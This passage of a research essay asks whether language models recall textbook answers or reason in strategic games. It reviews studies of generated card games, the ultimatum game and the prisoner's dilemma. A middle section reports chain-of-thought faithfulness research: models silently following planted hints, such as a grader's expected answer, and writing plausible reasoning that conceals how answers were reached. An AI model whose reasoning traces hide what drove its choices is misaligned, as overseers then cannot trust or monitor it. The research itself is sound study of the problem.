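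Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). They say that it answered textbook games perfectly, though they give no table of those results. On random tables, it had four attempts at each game, and a game counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Its results were still poor:

| Method | 2×2 games | 3×3 games | 5×5 games |
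|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Equal probability for every move | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Single move with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

The single-move rule takes little work. The row player finds the lowest number in each row and picks the row where that number is highest, and the column player does the reverse. This gives the exact equilibrium in about two thirds of random 2×2 games. A model that compared the numbers at all sensibly should have come close to 72%, so the tested model's 34% is hard to explain if it was working out its answers.

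The solved examples made the results worse, and Nie and colleagues suspect that the examples led the model to imitate a template. With 50 games of each size, the standard errors are at most 7 percentage points, which is too small to change the overall pattern.

It is less clear that losing the names caused the drop. The textbook games that the paper mentions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, can often be answered with a single move, while the random tables usually require probabilities for two players, so the tables are harder as well as unnamed. A cleaner comparison would remove the textbook games' names but keep their payoffs, then keep the names but replace the payoffs.

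Another problem is that the model had to reply with only a strictly formatted list of numbers, which left no space for written working. Under the same requirement, the larger Qwen3-32B produced a readable answer only 8% of the time and solved almost nothing. Nie and colleagues rightly decline to treat that as a measure of its reasoning. Some of the smaller model's failures may have the same cause.

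Training used only 2×2 and 3×3 games, but the trained model solved 61% of 5×5 games. Reordering the rows and columns, or adding a constant to every payoff, hardly changed the quality of its answers. Nie and colleagues also hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding moves that no sensible player would use. The trained model solved 95% of these, compared with 1% of ordinary 12×12 games. Because every table was new, the model was not repeating stored solutions. It had learned a procedure that used the payoffs and could ignore irrelevant ones, although the procedure failed in large games.

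The same small model could fail at random tables before training and solve many of them afterwards. Its results before training reflect what it had learned by then, so they can't support a general claim that language models only recall known games.

### Card games that no model had seen

Larger models from 2026 do much better on new games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that invents two-player card games with betting and writes a rulebook for each. They picked 50 varied games and had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches.

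One of the games has eight cards, and each player holds three. Between two rounds of betting, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% risk of paying a chip. At the end, a hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. A model may have been trained on a lot of text about poker, but that text is very unlikely to have included this game or its solution.

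The researchers could calculate the equilibrium for 27 of the games. In 24 of those games, they measured the regret of each decision, which is the number of chips it gave up compared with the best available move, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that the researchers added to the tournament in September 2026, chose a move with zero regret 99.1% of the time. Ten models also played against the equilibrium strategy itself. The five strongest broke even on average, while the three weakest lost about 0.9 chips per deal.

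Zero regret is a less demanding standard than low exploitability. In the tripled rock-paper-scissors, every move has zero regret against an equilibrium opponent, so a player who always chose rock would score 100%. The card games are a better test because they contain many moves that a good player should never make. But some of their decisions must be easy, because even the weakest group of models had zero regret 89% of the time in the easiest third of the games. That group fell to 69% in the hardest third, while Astra stayed above 98%. The evidence is thinnest for the hardest third, because only two of its 16 games were small enough to score.

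Shadarevian and colleagues also checked whether models vary their moves as the equilibrium requires by repeating identical prompts ten times at points where a good player should randomise. No model mixed its moves in the right proportions, and Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points. An opponent who knew this could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal by exploiting it, so the fault is small in these games, though it would be disastrous in rock-paper-scissors.

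The models may have been recalling general lessons from poker, such as when to bluff. Shadarevian and colleagues accept that new games rule out only a memorised solution, not the transfer of general strategic knowledge, and say this transfer is what they want to measure. Other results suggest that the knowledge isn't specific to betting. The ranking of models was similar in ten generated games without betting (rank correlation 0.83). Across six further games, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation, the pooled correlation was 0.95. These correlations compare models with one another, so they don't show how close any model came to the best play.

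Extra thinking should help a model that works out its moves more than one that recalls them. In all four model families tested, the version with more thinking won more chips. But the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it depended on three games.

Llama 3.3 earned full or nearly full marks in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but finished last of the twelve models in the card games by a wide margin. This supports the suspicion that its earlier high scores came from a habit of cooperating that happened to suit both games.

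The results for small and large models are compatible. Nie and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter model for exact probabilities without written working, while the strongest models in the card games were far more capable, could reason at length and only had to name one move. These two studies don't show how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to the task. Testing a current frontier model on the random tables, with and without room to reason, would help separate the two effects.

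### Testing for recall in the ultimatum game

The card games refute the general claim that language models merely recall answers, at least for the strongest models of 2026. They reveal little about how such a model plays a famous game. A model that can solve a new card game may still give the textbook answer from memory when it recognises the ultimatum game, just as a student who can derive a formula may still quote it from memory in an exam. Recalling the answer causes no error in the standard version of the game, because the textbook answer is right.

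The card games also leave out the main difficulty of the ultimatum game. Their prompts set maximising chips as the goal, and in the betting games one player's gain was always the other's loss, so there was no fair outcome to prefer. A model could play the card games perfectly and still reject an offer of 2 units out of 10 in a bargaining game with no stated goal.

The fifth premise also concerns GPT-4 as it was in November 2023, and testing later models can't show how that version reached its answers. Recall predicts the drop in GPT-4's acceptance of low offers after the extra turn, but so do the other explanations, such as a mistaken belief that another turn would follow. The premise is therefore still only a plausible guess.

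An experiment to test this could also generate new games. Suppose the responder receives y if she accepts and d if she rejects, and the experimenter draws both amounts at random from 1 to 10, leaving out ties. The experimenter prompts the model to end the game with as much money as possible, so it should accept when y is greater than d. A model that has memorised "accept any positive offer" will be right half the time, because y and d are equally likely to be the larger. One hundred such pairs would test the model far more thoroughly than a single changed game.

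The experimenter should present each pair twice, once as a named ultimatum game with the usual description of the players, and once as a plain choice between two sets of payoffs. If the model accepts bad offers only when the game is named, the name is prompting a remembered answer that overrides the payoffs. If it makes the same mistakes in both versions, it may be comparing the amounts badly or tending to say yes in general. If it is right nearly every time in both, the experimenter can add turns to the same random games, up to four or five, to find how many steps of backward induction the model can manage before its answers stop depending on the payoffs.

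## The model's written reasoning as evidence

The argument's sixth premise is that GPT-4's reasoning traces are evidence of recall. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes referred to the ultimatum game in its reasoning, and inferred that it may have memorised the rule for playing the game. This inference has three steps: GPT-4 wrote the game's name because it recognised the game, recognising the game led it to remember the textbook rule, and remembering the rule led it to accept the offer.

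The step from naming to recognition is fairly safe. The step from recognition to the textbook rule is weaker, because GPT-4 may instead have remembered how people play, as Bianchi and colleagues suggest in their appendix. Supporting the last step would require comparing trials in which GPT-4 named the game with trials in which it didn't, and they don't report that comparison.

Such remarks are also rare, according to the appendix, although it discusses the models in general and may not describe the two-turn trials. Suppose GPT-4 accepted 98% of positive offers and named the game in 5% of those trials. Even if it accepted every time it named the game, it must have accepted (0.98 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 97.9% of the other positive offers. The remarks alone therefore explain almost none of the acceptances.

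GPT-4 may have recognised the game without writing its name. It didn't have to name the game, and its whole reply had to fit within 400 tokens. If so, the traces provide no direct evidence of recall in the great majority of trials, and other evidence is needed to support it.

### Where the text comes from

GPT-4 wrote its reasoning in a labelled field before its answer, as the prompt required. What it wrote there could therefore influence its choice, unlike an explanation requested afterwards.

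Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write their own reasoning trace before they reply. Developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers, which encourages traces that lead to the right answer whether or not they describe how the model got there. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that such training made traces 10–14 points less faithful without reducing accuracy.

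Some providers show users only a summary of the trace. The model may have named the ultimatum game in the full trace even if the summary doesn't mention it. An experimenter who counts mentions of the game in summaries is partly measuring how the provider summarises.

### Planting a hint

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reports what produced the choice. Researchers usually can't tell what produced a choice by reading the trace, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

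Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), that cues such as a pattern in the position of the answers, or an answer attributed to an authority, changed the models' choices without appearing in their explanations. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

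Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six hints. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. A judging model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the tested models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

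These rates depend heavily on who does the judging. Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and the two methods disagreed most about some of the individual hints:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
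| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, while the judge had to decide whether the model relied on the professor's view. A model may mention the professor, dismiss the suggestion and still give the suggested answer. GPT-4 could likewise mention the ultimatum game without relying on its textbook solution.

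DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. An experimenter therefore has no single rate for correcting a count of remarks about the ultimatum game.

Some of the traces that don't mention the hint may also be accurate. The hint about an earlier conversation changed the answer in 650 of 5,976 runs, compared with 3,232 for the hint giving an unauthorised answer. If the extra wording alone would have moved 2% of answers to the suggested option, it would account for about 120 switches under each hint. That would be 18% of the switches under the first hint and 4% under the second. In those cases, a model that didn't mention the hint would have left nothing out.

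Young's comparison of traces with final replies shows that results can depend on which text a researcher reads. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but replies that simply give the answer would also produce it.

### Causes that a model has to infer

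These studies state their hints outright, but in the ultimatum game a model may have to infer from the rules which game it is playing. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models for opinions, for example on whether a county board should agree to resettle Afghan refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's own views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to work out those views. It arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

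Gema and colleagues then took the answers that matched the user's views and measured how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The traces of all 15 models recorded this less often when the model had to infer the views, and less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in a message. The difference between tool and message ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Missed evidence doesn't explain these results. Pooled across models, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the user's views in every condition, and each of the 11 models tested separately could identify the views from the material alone more than 80% of the time.

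If the same holds for recognising a game, a model that recognises the ultimatum game from its rules will often not write this down. The comparison is loose, since a user's politics and the name of a game are different kinds of information. Young also cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones, and a remembered solution to the ultimatum game would be a helpful hint.

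### Cutting and editing the trace

Planted hints can reveal what a trace leaves out, and researchers change the trace's text to find out whether it affects the answer at all. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the model gives the same answer without its reasoning, it probably didn't need the reasoning to reach that answer.

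The results varied widely between tasks. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning and let it continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. After they changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In that case, the written calculation affected the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that inserted mistakes changed the answer much more often when the model had broken the question into smaller ones.

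Two further changes tested whether the reasoning helped for some reason other than its content. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone didn't help. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a hidden message in the wording.

Lanham and colleagues found that the model relied less on its reasoning for easier addition problems, and that larger models relied on it less in most tasks. The final responder's decision in the ultimatum game is also very easy, so GPT-4 may have been ready to accept before it wrote anything. If so, its remark about the ultimatum game did not cause the choice. Lanham and colleagues point out that such reasoning can still be accurate, but the model writing it before choosing is not evidence that it is.

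Researchers have since refined these tests. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts single steps at different points, removes everything after them, and tracks the model's internal states as well as its answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes another 2026 study in which answers came from two competing processes, reasoning and retrieval. In models trained to imitate a larger model, retrieval dominated, and the models wrote plausible reasoning to justify answers they had retrieved. Bianchi and colleagues suspect something similar of GPT-4, but the study doesn't show that GPT-4 reasoned this way.

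### Rationales in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) rely much more heavily on the models' written reasoning. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models and simple programs such as tit for tat. The models wrote a short rationale before each move, nearly 32,000 in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models could not have decided how to play by recalling published research, and that the models' written reasoning was "instrumental" to their decisions.

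The choices do provide good evidence that one model took account of the rules. After each round, the match ended with a probability stated in the prompt. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. If c is the probability of another round, always cooperating earns 3 / (1 − c) on average, and always defecting earns 5 + c / (1 − c). Cooperating therefore earns more when c is above one half, which is the case when the chance of ending is 10% or 25% but not when it is 75%.

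Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of moves when the chance of the game ending was 10%, 77% when it was 25%, and 2% when it was 75%. At the same probabilities, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of moves. Anyone can tell from these rates, without reading a rationale, that Gemini's choices depended on the stated probability in roughly the right way.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also compared how often the models cooperated when their rationales mentioned the length of the game and when they didn't. The results for Gemini were:

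| Tournament | Length mentioned | Length not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 87% of 696 | 85% of 381 |
| 10%, with a random player added each phase | 93% of 213 | 14% of 22 |
| 25% chance of ending | 63% of 120 | 82% of 98 |
| 75% chance of ending | 1% of 146 | 0% of 2 |

Thinking about the length of the game is unlikely to have raised cooperation by 2 percentage points in one tournament and 80 in another with the same chance of ending. The opponent's last move may explain much of the difference. After the opponent defected, Gemini may have written only that it should retaliate, and then defected. The researchers could check this by comparing rationales that follow the same move by the opponent.

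A model can also mention a relevant fact without acting on it. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini noted that probability in one rationale but chose to cooperate because this "could foster trust". Payne and Alloui-Cros introduce this as a decision to defect, though the rationale ends in cooperation. They also conclude that GPT-4o mini thought about the length of the game only 30% of the time in that tournament, but that figure is based on only 10 rationales.

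The counts depend on how two other models, a version of Gemini and Claude 3 Haiku, coded a 10% sample. They agreed on 84% of the codes about the length of the game and 87% of those about the opponent. Gemini counted a rationale as modelling the opponent only if it contained an explicit hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, while Claude counted any response to past moves. The comparisons above leave out cases where the coders disagreed. Many rationales end by stating the move, so the coders could probably see the choice the reasoning was supposed to explain.

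### Stated beliefs and actual concessions

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether negotiators act on what they write. Two copies of Qwen3-235B bargained over a car, with ten terms to settle, including the price, colour and warranty. Each copy had its own private weights for how much each term mattered. In some conditions, the buyer, the seller or both also received a ranked list of what the other side wanted, with advice to use it to their own advantage. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

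A separate model extracted each player's beliefs about the other side from its trace. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the beliefs extracted from informed buyers' traces were right about one of the seller's five most important terms and which way the seller wanted it to go. Informed players could simply copy this from the list of the other side's priorities in their prompt, but uninformed players also did better than chance, so they must have inferred something from the conversation.

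Knowing the other player's preferences didn't reliably help the player who knew them. When only the seller knew the buyer's preferences, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is less than two, so it could be chance.

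To find out why, Cosentino and colleagues checked whether each change in an offer moved towards what the player believed the other side wanted, and whether it also improved the terms that mattered most to the player. Sellers tended to give buyers what they believed the buyers wanted. Players who made such concessions typically gained almost nothing or lost value themselves. Requiring players to write down what they would give and ask for in return did not make the deals more efficient. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, informed sellers again failed to benefit, although the buyers behaved differently.

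The instructions may be part of the reason, since they told players that reaching a deal was important and, later in the negotiation, told them to converge. A seller who followed this advice might concede too readily despite understanding the buyer. Even so, the results show that a correct statement in a trace doesn't establish that the model used it well. In the three-turn ultimatum game, GPT-4 could have written that a rejection would leave it with nothing and still rejected an offer of 2 units.

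### What traces are good for

Traces can still be useful. When a task needs several steps, the model can do the calculation in its written reasoning, as it did in the television problem. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that traces can be highly informative for monitoring a model even when they are not fully faithful.

Written reasoning is especially good for exposing mistakes that would otherwise look like preferences. In one of Bianchi and colleagues' trading games, GPT-4 considered an offer that would leave it with 29 units and called this "an improvement from my starting 30 resources". From the choice alone, a researcher might have concluded that GPT-4 was generous or wanted a more even mixture of goods. In 20% of its buying and selling games, GPT-3.5 restated its goal as selling for exactly 40 units of currency, which was only the production cost. A low price in those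 games reflects a misread instruction more than poor bargaining.

An experimenter can also use a remark in a trace to decide what to test next. If GPT-4 rejected 2 units on the last turn and wrote that it would wait for a better offer, she should tell the model which turn is last and see whether it accepts more often. This test is needed even if the remark seems to explain the rejection, because the model may have written a plausible reason for a choice that had some other cause.

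### A better test of the sixth premise

An experimenter who wants to use the traces should code all of them, not pick out interesting examples. The coders should not know what the model chose. Gema and colleagues achieved this by having a judging model assess the trace without seeing the final answer, and assess the answer separately. In the ultimatum game, the experimenter should also remove any sentence in the trace that announces the choice, and hide the size of the offer where possible. For each trace, the coders could record whether the model:

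- names the ultimatum game;
- states the textbook rule;
- compares the payoffs from accepting and rejecting;
- expects another turn;
- objects that the offer is unfair.

At least two coders should code the traces independently. When a remark is rare, they can agree on most traces by chance. If each coder marks a random 5% of traces as naming the game, they can be expected to agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of traces. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With chance agreement at 90.5%, an observed agreement of 95% would give a kappa of only (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

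The next step is to compare acceptance with and without the remark, separately for each offer. Suppose a model accepts 20% of offers of 1 and all offers of 5, whether or not it names the game. If it names the game in 50 of 100 trials at the lower offer and 10 of 100 at the higher one, then across both offers it accepts in 20 of the 60 trials where it names the game (33%) and 100 of the 140 where it doesn't (71%). The pooled rates make naming the game appear to reduce acceptance, although it has no effect at either offer.

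This comparison would be more informative in the three-turn game, because GPT-4 accepted nearly everything in the two-turn game. If recalling the textbook rule led GPT-4 to accept, it should have accepted low offers more often in the three-turn trials where it named the game. But this difference is hard to detect when the model rarely names the game. Suppose it does so in 5 of 100 trials at an offer of 2, and accepts in all 5 of those trials and in 47 of the other 95. Fisher's exact test then gives a p-value of 0.057.

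Controlling whether the model thinks of the ultimatum game is more efficient. The experimenter can name the game in the prompt in half the trials and disguise it in the rest, keeping the payoffs and rules the same. If the model allows it, she can also edit the trace, beginning it with "This is a version of the ultimatum game" in half the trials and with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "This is a game with two players", in the other half. The model then continues the reasoning. She shouldn't add that rational players accept any positive offer, because that would give the model the answer.

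If naming the game makes the model accept more low offers, recognising the game can influence its choice. If naming makes it accept fewer, the name may be prompting it to imitate human players. If naming makes no difference, either recognition doesn't matter or the model had already recognised the game in both conditions. The experimenter can distinguish these last two explanations by asking a separate copy of the model whether the disguised game resembles any it knows. None of these results could establish why GPT-4 accepted in the original trials, but they would provide a measured effect instead of a guess based on a few remarks.

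### Recording what players look at

Economists faced a similar problem because people's explanations of their own choices may also be unreliable. Johnson, Camerer, Sen and Rymon (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, recorded which information people looked at while they bargained. The sum to divide shrank from $5 to $2.50 and then $1.25 over three rounds. Boxes on a computer screen hid these amounts, and each box opened only while the player held the mouse pointer over it.

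Whoever makes the last offer can keep nearly all of the final $1.25. The other player must therefore offer about $1.25 in the second round, which leaves about $1.25 for herself, so the opening offer should also be about $1.25. People usually offered more. They concentrated on the first-round amount, and in some trials they never opened one of the later boxes. A player who doesn't know how much is available in the last round can't be working backward from it. After the researchers taught people backward induction, they looked at the later amounts more and offered close to $1.25.

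An experimenter could do something similar with a language model by leaving some facts out of the prompt and letting the model request them through a tool. In the ultimatum game, the prompt could omit what the responder receives if she rejects the offer and whether another turn follows. If the model accepts an offer of 2 units without requesting the payoff from rejecting, its choice can't have depended on the actual payoff, even if its trace describes a careful comparison.

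A model that requests information doesn't necessarily use it, since Cosentino and colleagues' sellers had useful information and gained nothing from it. The experimenter should therefore also vary the payoff for rejecting an offer, for example between 0 and 3 units, and check whether the model's response to an offer of 2 changes. Offering the tool may itself encourage the model to check facts it would otherwise have ignored, so she should also run the same trials with all the facts in the prompt.
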